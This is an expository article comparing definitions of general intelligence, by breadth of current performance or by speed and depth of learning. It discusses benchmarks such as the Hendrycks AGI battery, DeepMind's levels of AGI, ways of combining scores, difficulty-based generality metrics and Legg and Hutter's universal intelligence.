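# Defining General Intelligence by Breadth of Domains or by Speed and Depth of Learning

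## The two questions behind any definition of general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many different kinds of problem, rather than one kind very well. Psychologists use the phrase about people, zoologists use it when comparing species, and computer scientists use it about machines, mostly as part of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Everyone agrees that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence, but people disagree about harder cases, largely because "dealing with" a problem can mean being able to solve it now or being able to learn how.

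Suppose one machine can do a thousand jobs, from drafting wills to welding pipe, as well as a competent professional, but cannot learn another. A second machine starts out unable to do any job but can learn any job in a week. If it keeps what it learns, it will match the first machine's total after a thousand weeks, a little over nineteen years, and from then on it can do more jobs. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about which machine is more general, because the answer depends on whether "general" refers to what a system can already do or what it could learn to do.

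A similar disagreement arose in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. That month, Musser asked researchers whether AGI had arrived and reported their incompatible answers in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google held that AGI came years ago with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things they hadn't been trained to do. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet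 and would learn better than a person does from far less reading.

### Basic terms

A *task* is a single problem or activity with some way of scoring success, such as beating a given opponent at chess or stopping a leak under a sink. A *domain* is a family of tasks that share objects, rules and useful knowledge, such as chess or plumbing. The borders between domains are partly a matter of choice. Law could be counted as one domain or thirty, so a count of domains is somewhat unreliable on its own.

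*Skill* is how well a system performs a given task now, whatever it took to reach that level. Two chess programs that win equally often have equal skill, even if programmers wrote one program's strategy by hand and the other learned by playing itself millions of times.

A *prior* is knowledge or bias that a system has about a task before it has any experience of it. For example, bees hatch with a prior for building comb. This prior is *domain-specific* because it helps only with building comb, whereas an expectation that objects persist when out of sight helps in nearly every domain. *Experience* is the data, practice or interaction from which a system learns, such as playing games or fitting pipes under a plumber's supervision.

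*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. A schoolchild who reaches club strength at chess after a few hundred games is more sample-efficient than a program that needs a few million. *Depth* is the highest level a system reaches in a domain after ample learning. The program may well reach greater depth than the child, because it can keep improving long after the child has levelled off.

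A learning curve relates these terms by plotting *s*(*n*), a system's skill at a task after *n* units of experience. The value *s*(0) reflects the system's priors. The smaller the *n* at which the system first reaches a target skill level, the better its sample efficiency for that level. Its depth is the skill level at which the curve flattens out. Curves can cross, so a slow learner may finish higher than a quick one, and a single number for "learning ability" has to give more weight to one part of the curve than another.

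Two more terms cover breadth. *Performance breadth* is the range of tasks a system can already do at a stated level. *Learnable range* is the range of domains in which it can become competent, given experience of them. The fixed machine in the workshop has a performance breadth of a thousand jobs and cannot extend it. The learner starts with a performance breadth of zero, but every job is in its learnable range.

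### Doing or learning, and over what scope

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI along two axes. One separates systems that must *do* tasks out of the box from systems that must be able to *learn* them. The other is scope, with four settings: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything humans can do that is important. Four well-known definitions fall into place like this:

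- OpenAI's charter of 2018, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work": doing, over the important part of what humans do.
- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult: doing, over what humans can do with their minds.
- Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments": doing, over anything, since their range takes in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.
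- François Chollet in 2019, efficiency in acquiring new skills, given the system's priors and experience: learning, over roughly the human range, because Chollet wants a measure of human-like generality.

Goldfeder's group, which includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, proposes its own term for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. The definition is based on learning and covers anything important. The group deliberately leaves "general" out of the name because it holds that no real system, including humans, is general.

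The scope axis is fairly clear, but the axis between doing and learning is less so, as the placing of Legg and Hutter shows. Goldfeder and colleagues put them on the side of doing because their measure rewards results. But an agent that starts out ignorant of its surroundings has to learn before it can get results, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accordingly treats Legg and Hutter as a source for a definition about *acquiring* and deploying competence in any domain, "given sufficient time and information". A machine that needs ten thousand years to learn plumbing satisfies that last clause, so the definition leaves out learning efficiency, which Chollet set out to measure, even though the paper cites him as a refinement.

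Some definitions treat learning as one ability among several. In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind, Legg among them, proposed comparing machines with a sample of adults on ten faculties, including learning, perception, memory and reasoning. A system would have to match the median person on all ten. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reports the proposal among several rival attempts at measurement. Under such a scheme the fixed machine fails outright, but a system gets no extra credit for learning faster than the median person. In practice, definitions often differ more in how much weight they give learning than in whether they include it.

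How *well* a system performs is also a separate matter. Musser observes that a calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People now often use "AGI" to mean a machine cleverer than any human, which conflates breadth with level of performance. Others use it to mean a conscious machine. Goldfeder's group considers inner experience as a third axis but leaves it out because it gives engineers no test that a system could fail.

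### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. He warned that molecular manufacturing and "advanced artificial general intelligence" could set off an arms race. He was describing systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in nearly any industrial or military operation. He also noted that such a machine can be copied without the twenty years of schooling a person needs. In the workshop example, a thousand copies of the learner could therefore cover all thousand jobs in a week, if the buyer can afford them.

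Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and the term was later reinvented. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative. "Strong AI" was in use, but it implied that everyone else's work was weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls not loving the term and concedes that "general" is problematic because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. He uses the word only to convey that some systems can be more general than others.

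Gubrud and Goertzel both defined general intelligence by what a system can do and what it can learn. Under the definition in Goertzel's book, systems must handle many kinds of complex problem in many different settings, and must also be able to learn how to deal with problems "that they didn't know about at their time of creation". Later definitions tended to keep only one of these requirements. The OpenAI charter mentions work but not learning, and in a casual definition he gave *The Atlantic* in 2025, Legg described an agent that can do the cognitive things people typically do. Kahn asks which things and which people are meant.

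### Spearman's g is a different idea

Goertzel lists as one merit of the new name that it recalls the *g* factor, the "general intelligence" that IQ tests are supposed to measure. This association has probably done some harm, because a single mind does not have *g* in the way it has a range of skills.

In the early twentieth century the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest. Marks in French and English, for instance, correlated at 0.67, so that one set of marks accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the other. Spearman proposed that each score has a shared part and a part of its own. In modern notation, person *i*'s score on test *j* is

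*x*<sub>ij</sub> = *λ*<sub>j</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

where *g*<sub>i</sub> is the person's standing on the common factor, *λ*<sub>j</sub> (the loading) is how strongly test *j* depends on it, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is whatever is peculiar to that person on that test. With scores put on a standard scale and the peculiar parts unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is simply the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Spearman's French marks correlated with the common factor at 0.88, more closely than with the marks in English.

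This model describes only differences among people. If everyone in a population had the same *g*, the factor would explain no variation and the correlations would fall to zero, even though nobody had become less able. Likewise, a single machine has no *g* until someone compares it with others.

Finding such a factor also does not show that anything in the population can learn. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" made by bundling many narrow programs into one. It is terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some, and superhuman at a few. If several copies run on different amounts of computing hardware, those with more hardware will do better at many tasks. Their scores will correlate and a statistician will extract a common factor, even if no copy can apply what it knows to a new domain. MIRI warns against taking the comparison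 with humans too far, since people with higher IQs do not have much larger brains, but the logical point does not depend on that comparison.

People who learn equally quickly may also show no positive correlations between their scores on different tasks. If a hundred such people each spent ten years on one trade, the best welder would know little law and the best lawyer would weld badly, although every one of them could have learned either trade. The existence of *g* in humans is some evidence that different mental tasks draw on shared resources, but we cannot use it to decide whether to call a system general for what it does or for what it can learn.

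### How to judge a definition when usage does not settle it

No experiment could show that "general intelligence" means learning rather than doing, and a survey of usage would find both meanings. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem with the word "probability", and in 1950 he set out a method he called explication, which replaces an inexact everyday concept with a more exact one built for a purpose. He wrote that asking whether the replacement is right or wrong "makes no good sense", and that one should ask whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes four criteria he used to judge a replacement, each a matter of degree.

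The new concept should be *close to the ordinary idea*, meaning that it can replace the old one in most cases. Some departures are useful, as when biologists improved zoology by no longer classing whales as fish, against common speech. But a definition can be exact and simple and still be too far from the ordinary idea. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of defining intelligence as one's time over 100 metres, which measures something else. A definition of AGI has the same problem. According to press reports that Kahn cites, a 2023 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is easy to check, but a program that only placed advertisements would pass if it earned enough, and a brilliant machine that nobody paid for would fail.

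*Exactness* means explicit rules of use that connect the concept to others in a science. "What people can typically do" is weak on exactness until someone specifies which people and which things. *Fruitfulness* means that the concept helps in stating general laws. For general intelligence, a fair test would be whether a difference in two systems' scores helps predict how they will do on tasks nobody has tried them on. *Simplicity* comes last, as a way to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the other criteria. Carnap did not insist on numbers, and thought a ranking might be the most that is useful for some psychological concepts.

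These aims conflict. The AI researcher Pei Wang, who adopts Carnap's list in *Working Definition*, notes that a more exact and simpler definition is often further from the original word's meaning, and advises against pressing any one requirement too hard. This leaves much room for judgment, and people who applied the list reached different definitions. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, used a version of the four criteria and arrived at "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which belongs on the learning side. Chen applied the same four to six families of definition, including learning efficiency, and favoured the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions.

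Goldfeder and colleagues use different criteria, requiring a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They reject human-centred definitions as inconsistent because they think a definition that claims generality must be general in a meaningful way. Carnap's more relaxed standard, which lets a technical term depart from the literal sense of its words when that is useful, seems better here. Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger case on assessability. A definition based on learning comes with an obvious quantity to measure, the speed of adaptation to a new task, whereas one based on doing needs an ever-growing set of benchmarks. But somebody still has to choose the tasks on which to measure speed.

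The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to the whole procedure, saying that replacing a puzzling concept with a tidy one is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many puzzles exist only because ordinary words are vague, and disappear once the words are made precise. Strawson's objection has some force when someone asks whether a machine is *really* intelligent and gets a figure for sample efficiency, but less if that person had treated two questions as one.

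Carnap found that rival theorists of probability were attacking one another's definitions when they were defining different things. Some meant how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and others meant how often an event happens in the long run. He kept both concepts and gave them separate names. Performance breadth and learnable range look like a similar pair, so a good measure of one shouldn't be faulted for not measuring the other. But they are more closely linked than Carnap's two concepts, because a good learner left alone for nineteen years becomes a machine that does a thousand jobs, while a frequency never turns into a degree of support.

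## Breadth as performance across many kinds of task

Performance breadth is the easier of the two notions to measure, because an examiner can ignore how a system came by its skills. Suppose the examiner draws up a list of tasks, gives each task *t* a weight *w*<sub>t</sub> (the weights add up to one), and sets a pass level *θ*. If *s*<sub>t</sub> is the system's skill at task *t*, its breadth at that level is the total weight of the tasks it passes:

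*B*(*θ*) = Σ *w*<sub>t</sub>, summed over the tasks with *s*<sub>t</sub> ≥ *θ*

If the test covers a thousand equally weighted jobs and the pass level is professional competence, the fixed machine in the workshop example has a breadth of 1 and the untrained learner has a breadth of 0. The examiner chooses the jobs, the weights and the pass level, and most disputes among people who define generality this way are about one of these choices.

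### Levels of performance and levels of generality

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with humans, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes both definitions and likens the scheme to the graded standards for self-driving cars. Morris's group calls performance "depth", but it describes what a system can do now, regardless of what it might learn later.

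Performance runs from level 0 (no AI) to level 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), define levels 2 to 5 by comparison with skilled adults: "competent" is the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. Level 1 is "emerging". AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a virtuoso but narrow system, while the leading AI systems of 2024 were general but only at the emerging level. Comparing systems with *skilled* adults, rather than all adults, makes the test much harder. Most adults know no Finnish, so a program that knew ten Finnish words would outperform the median adult but not the median Finnish translator.

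A table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) defines the "general" class as covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. But a competent general system only has to reach the median on most of these tasks. A machine that cannot learn could therefore qualify by doing well at everything else, if the examiner treats learning as one task among many.

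That table also has a middle class, "broad", for systems that handle diverse tasks in several domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further and grade generality on its own series of levels. This makes sense because a program that handled all office paperwork and nothing else would be broader than AlphaGo and narrower than a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that generality alone would not transform a society. The technology would also have to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

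OpenAI's charter replaces the list of tasks with "economically valuable work" and requires a system to outperform humans at most of it. One advantage is that buyers, rather than the examiner, set the weights through what they pay for. But "most" is still ambiguous. If a fifth of workers earn half of all wages, a system that surpasses only those workers covers half the work by value and a fifth by headcount. The weights can also change. When machines make a service very cheap, people may spend less on it overall, and a growing share of their spending will go to work that machines cannot do. A system could then improve at every job without getting closer to "most" of the value. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (September 2026), Bauschard judged that the public evidence for GPT-6 Astra did not yet meet the charter's standard.

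### A battery of tests based on human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) built a much more detailed test in *A Definition of AGI*. They wanted to make the phrase "well-educated adult" exact, and they took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence. The model has three layers, with the general factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as working memory and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as induction and spatial scanning at the bottom. Psychologists developed these groupings over about a century by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow the model.

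Hendrycks's group uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and divides each into narrower parts with their own pass marks or worked examples. Knowledge of science, for example, is worth two points. A system earns one point for top grades in the US Advanced Placement exams for physics, chemistry or biology, and another for top grades in a second of these subjects. The third subject earns nothing extra, because the test requires only appreciable knowledge of science. Induction is worth four points. The group measures it with two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve working out the missing piece of a pattern. The system takes the puzzles once as text and once as images. Each time, a result below the human median earns nothing, one between the median and the 90th percentile earns one point, and anything higher earns two.

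| Ability (10 points each) | Example of what the system must do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top grades in Advanced Placement exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Score at least 4 out of 6 on graduate-admission essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve over 95% of a set of school word problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Beat most people at Raven's matrices | 0 | 7 |
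| Working memory | Answer questions about a film it has just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Make up answers to under 5% of factual questions | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell whether a filmed scene is physically possible | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech and keep a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
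| Speed | Read, react and move a pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models score zero on storing long-term memories. In one test, the examiner shows the system a 3,000-word story, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then asks about the plot in a new session with internet search and other tools switched off. Other tests check whether it still remembers a cipher it learned or a user's preferences about commas. The two models fail because their parameters stay fixed after training and a new session retains nothing from the last one. Users get around this by putting old material into the model's current input. Hendrycks's group calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they require a lot of computation and do not scale to weeks of experience. The battery tests learning mainly through these memory tests, so learning counts for roughly a tenth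 of the total score.

Many parts of the test are all-or-nothing, so a total of 57% does not mean that GPT-5 is 57% as capable as an educated adult. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test on which people average 88.9%. The pass mark for the full test is 80%, and GPT-5 received no points for visual reasoning. It also made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on the factual test in the table, which lost it four points. A later model could improve a great deal on both tests with no change in its total, and then gain several points at once.

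The top of the scale is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% requires competition-level algebra and a result in the top tenth on Raven's matrices, which many graduates would not achieve. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to the DeepMind levels, argues that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance.

On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both long superseded. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, when it runs inside software that lets it act as an agent, but he did not measure this. It is unclear whether notes kept by that software would count, because the test bans external tools. AGI Society collected results for GPT-6 Astra, but they come from other tests and cannot be converted into a score on this one.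 Khoja, who helped write the definition, estimated in October 2025 that a public model had a 50% chance of scoring above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott thought memory storage was the only gap that needed a breakthrough.

### How to combine uneven scores

Adding up points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. If system A scores 60% on each of the ten abilities, and system B scores 100% on six and 0% on four, both have an arithmetic mean of 60%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A still gets 60%, but B gets 0% because a single zero makes the product zero.

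Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticises the equal-weight average on these grounds. Both means belong to a family with one adjustable number, *p*:

*M*<sub>p</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/p</sup>

The result is the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and approaches the lowest single score as *p* falls towards minus infinity. System A gets 60% at every *p*. System B gets 60% at *p* = 1, 36% at *p* = ½, and 0% at *p* = 0 or below. Fourati averages the results over *p* from −1 to 1, which would give A 60% and B about 16%. On the same measure, GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

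GPT-5's exact geometric mean is 0%, because it scored zero on memory storage. Fourati replaces that zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks and reports 16%. A floor of one percent would have given 39%, and a floor of one billionth 8%, so the figure mostly reflects the choice of floor. The 24% also depends on the floor, but less strongly.

The appropriate mean depends on how tasks combine abilities. Suppose the scores of A and B are independent chances of success. On jobs that use one randomly chosen ability, both systems succeed 60% of the time. On jobs that use two, A succeeds 36% of the time and B 33%, and on jobs that use five, A succeeds 8% of the time and B 2%. So A is the better generalist, but by much less than their geometric means of 60% and 0% suggest. On jobs that need all ten abilities, B always fails and A fails more than 99% of the time, which is hard to see from A's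 geometric mean.

Fourati also appeals to human psychology, where abilities tend to go together and a severe deficit in one impairs the rest. Hendrycks's group doubts that such patterns apply to machines, and chose equal weights partly to stay neutral about which abilities matter most. But it accepts much of the criticism, warning that a system that scored 90% overall and 0% on memory storage would be badly impaired, and it recommends publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a separate score for each family of abilities, based on the system's worst result among that family's tests. This prevents strong results from hiding weak ones, but one badly designed test can give a good system a low score.

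### Whether failures track difficulty

All these methods measure where a system fails, but the difficulty of the problems it fails on also matters. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) use difficulty to separate capability from generality, which the term "general intelligence" usually combines. Capability is the difficulty of the hardest problems a system can solve. Generality is how consistently it solves problems up to that limit. An assistant that could do any simple task but no complicated ones would have high generality and low capability.

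The researchers illustrate the idea with two agents, here called X and Y, that each answer 24 questions, four in each of six tasks. Both get 15 right. X gets some right in every task, while Y fails two tasks completely, so X looks more general. But when the researchers regroup the same questions into four domains, X fails every question in one of them. When they sort the questions by difficulty, Y does consistently well on the easy ones and its score drops sharply on harder ones, whereas X misses questions at every level. By their standard, Y is the more general agent.

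To make this exact, let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of problems of difficulty *h* that an agent solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

*Ψ* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

Generality is the reciprocal of the curve's spread, *S*, which measures how far the curve is from a single clean drop. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it is as general as possible. For a curve that never rises as difficulty increases, a formula that behaves this way is

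*S*² = 2 ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h* − *Ψ*²

Suppose each of the ten abilities has problems spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10, and system A scores 60% on each by solving every problem up to difficulty 6. Its capability is 6 and its spread is 0. System B scores 100% on six abilities and 0% on the other four, so it solves 60% of the problems at every difficulty. Its capability is also 6, but its spread is about 4.9. If A instead scored 60% on each ability by failing at random on easy and hard problems alike, its geometric mean would still be 60%, but its curve and generality would be the same as B's.

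In the experiments, capability and generality did not always rise together. On a letter-series puzzle, one human participant had lower capability but higher generality than a program. On a benchmark for simple learning programs, the programs had about the same capability as a group of people but higher generality.

The main problem with this metric is choosing a scale of difficulty. One can base the scale on the problem itself, such as its size or the memory needed to solve it, or on how many other agents solve it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice matters. The study gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when the scoring required consistent success across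 repeated tries and close variants of a question. Models from the same companies now help to prove new results in mathematics, so what people find difficult does not always match what models find difficult.

The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrong, so the results don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. If we ranked the questions by how much fine visual detail they require, the failures might look quite orderly, whereas a scale based on what people find hard will tend to make people look general.

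### A switchboard of narrow programs

Suppose a system consists of a thousand narrow programs, one for each task on an examiner's list, and a dispatcher that recognises each incoming task and sends it to the right program. If every program is excellent, the system passes every task, unlike MIRI's Kludge AI, which was terrible at most tasks. The system's performance breadth on the list is therefore 1, but many people would still hesitate to call it general.

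They might hesitate because it is a collection of parts, but this seems a weak reason, since brains have specialised parts too. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* makes a similar point using the tines, animals in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* that are each about as clever as a wolf but think as one person in packs of four or five. The post argues that an artificial pack would fail the Hendrycks group's test because the examiners disable tools. It adds that they let a model write out its reasoning, even though this also uses one strength to make up for a weakness. The claim about the pack goes too far, since the ban is on *external* tools, and the group suggests a memory module as a possible remedy for amnesia. But the post is right that someone has to decide what counts as part of a system.

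This question already arises in practice. Within days of the claims about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society pointed out that abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. But if OpenAI combined the two models into one product, that product would have the abilities of both.

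A better reason to hesitate is that the switchboard can do nothing outside its list. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine now known as Blockhead that holds a sensible conversation by looking up stored replies. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* connects this case with generalization, meaning how well a program would do on average over a range of possible inputs. Someone who sees how the machine works may lower their estimate of how well it would handle other inputs. On this view, the switchboard's construction matters as evidence of how it would do on tasks the examiner has not set, and is not a fault in itself.

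The most common objection to performance breadth is that a developer can achieve it one task at a time. Chollet holds that enough data or built-in knowledge can produce skill at any fixed task. If so, a high score on a published list of tasks may reflect only the data or knowledge the developer supplied for them.

One reply is to test systems on varied tasks without announcing them in advance. If a switchboard of separate programs covers a share *c* of a large pool of tasks, and the examiner draws *n* of them at random, the switchboard has a *c*<sup>n</sup> chance of being able to do them all. With 90% coverage and fifty tasks, that is about one in two hundred. Covering the pool also takes many more programs when tasks combine. A thousand jobs, in any of fifty languages and under any of two hundred sets of local rules, make ten million tasks. If a developer avoids writing a program for each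 one by building a single translator that all the jobs share, they have started to build a system that can handle combinations nobody listed.

This reply works well against a short list but less well against a switchboard with 99% coverage, which would pass all fifty tasks about 60% of the time. But a system that can do 99% of a very wide range of tasks does have great performance breadth, however its developer achieved it. The hidden test still cannot measure whether the system could learn a task from outside the pool, because every question came from the pool.

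### Generality as multitask learning

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence and measure breadth directly. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution *Q* of tasks:

*E*<sub>G</sub>(*M*) = 𝔼<sub>t∼Q</sub>[*f*<sub>M</sub>(*t*)]

Here *f*<sub>M</sub>(*t*) is model *M*'s performance on task *t*, from 0 to 1. This does not assume a permanent set of benchmark tasks or a hidden trait that explains success. Higher scores on puzzle tests of "intelligence" do not reliably predict which models people prefer to use or which do better at practical tasks.

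They argue that generality is best understood as a problem of multitask learning, in which one model trains on many tasks and can use what it learns from one to help with another. They offer a theorem that using *n* tasks instead of one tightens the bound on the gap between measured and true performance by a factor of about √*n*, so a hundred tasks would make the bound about ten times tighter. This is a good reason to use many tasks, but the guarantee covers only further tasks from the same distribution.

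Their own example has this limitation. In it, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a single quantity, "athletic intelligence", behind all three sports and cannot find one that works. The third aims at generality and succeeds, but this robot was also trained for polo. The example therefore shows that practising three sports is better than practising two, which the switchboard's builder could accept.

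Dhar and colleagues also borrow the idea of difficulty curves, and they argue that an average alone cannot distinguish a system that fails on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest. This sits awkwardly with their definition of generality as an average. Their formula for spread has a problem too:

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

where *h̄* is the average difficulty of the problems the model solves. For a system that solves everything up to difficulty *c* and nothing beyond, this comes to *c*³/12. A system that never fails below difficulty 10 therefore counts as *less* general than one that never fails below difficulty 5. Under the 2021 approach both would be perfectly general, which seems the better answer if generality and capability are to be separate.

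### Counting and weighting domains

A system that is perfect at law and useless at plumbing scores 50% if each counts as one domain. If the examiner divides law into thirty branches and leaves plumbing whole, the same system scores 97%.

Stricter ways of combining scores have the same problem. GPT-5 gets 70% for on-the-spot reasoning when Hendrycks's group adds up the parts, but Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of those parts would be 19% with the group's weights and 5% with equal weights. The geometric means are so low because GPT-5 scored zero on one small part, which tests whether a system can discover an unstated rule and adapt when it changes. If the group had merged that part with another, the zero might have disappeared.

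The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model bases its division of abilities on data about differences among people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that test designers usually leave out questions that everyone gets right, because such questions do not distinguish one person from another. The model's groupings therefore barely reflect skills that nearly all adults share, like recognising a cup, even if they are hard for machines. Hendrycks's group adds some tasks of this kind but leaves out movement and touch, because it wants to measure minds rather than bodies.

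Others choose domains by their economic importance. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) picked eleven in which they expect frontier AI to be most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. They consider it a mistake to weight domains by their share of GDP or to follow an official list of occupations, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. The best model scored 12% on their test in November 2026. An investor might reasonably want that score, but it is probably not a good measure of how versatile a system is, because the chosen domains leave out so much ordinary work.

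Difficulty curves don't require borders between domains, but they still weight the kinds of problem, because the share solved at difficulty *h* depends on how many problems of each kind the examiner includes at that difficulty.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues formally that no notion of generality is independent of the distribution of tasks, and that claims about generality must also specify a performance measure and a resource budget. He further argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system lose its status as generally intelligent, if the change gives more weight to tasks it fails. For example, suppose a definition requires success on 99% of tasks and a system achieves exactly that. If the examiner moves 1% of the total weight onto tasks the system fails, its score drops to about 98% and it no longer qualifies. Because the score has hardly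 changed, the result is a stronger objection to yes-or-no definitions than to graded ones.

An examiner who includes every possible task instead of choosing a list must still decide which tasks count for more, because infinitely many tasks cannot all have the same positive weight if the weights must add up to one.

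## Breadth as success in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) measure intelligence by success across every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. They wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a dog, a fly or a chess program, without exam questions written for people. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and expressed that summary as an equation.

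### Agents, environments and rewards

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, and its *environment* is whatever it interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a *reward*, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Formally, the agent *π* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of interaction, and the environment *μ* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The definition does not restrict how the agent works internally.

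Rewards let an examiner set a goal without using language, much as a trainer uses treats with a dog. Since the environment determines the rewards, each environment is in effect a task with its own scoring rule. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, an agent that keeps track of the results will switch to guessing two.

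How we add up rewards can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds their totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 rounds they are 900 and 936. Legg and Hutter let each environment determine how much early and late rewards count. It can give rewards early or late, as long as their total never exceeds 1. The expected total for agent *π* in environment *μ* is *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>.

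### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments and justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An IQ test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. One polynomial fits all four numbers and continues with 58, but the expected answer is 10. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to make guesses like this constantly, and Legg and Hutter want an agent to do better on average if it prefers the simpler guess.

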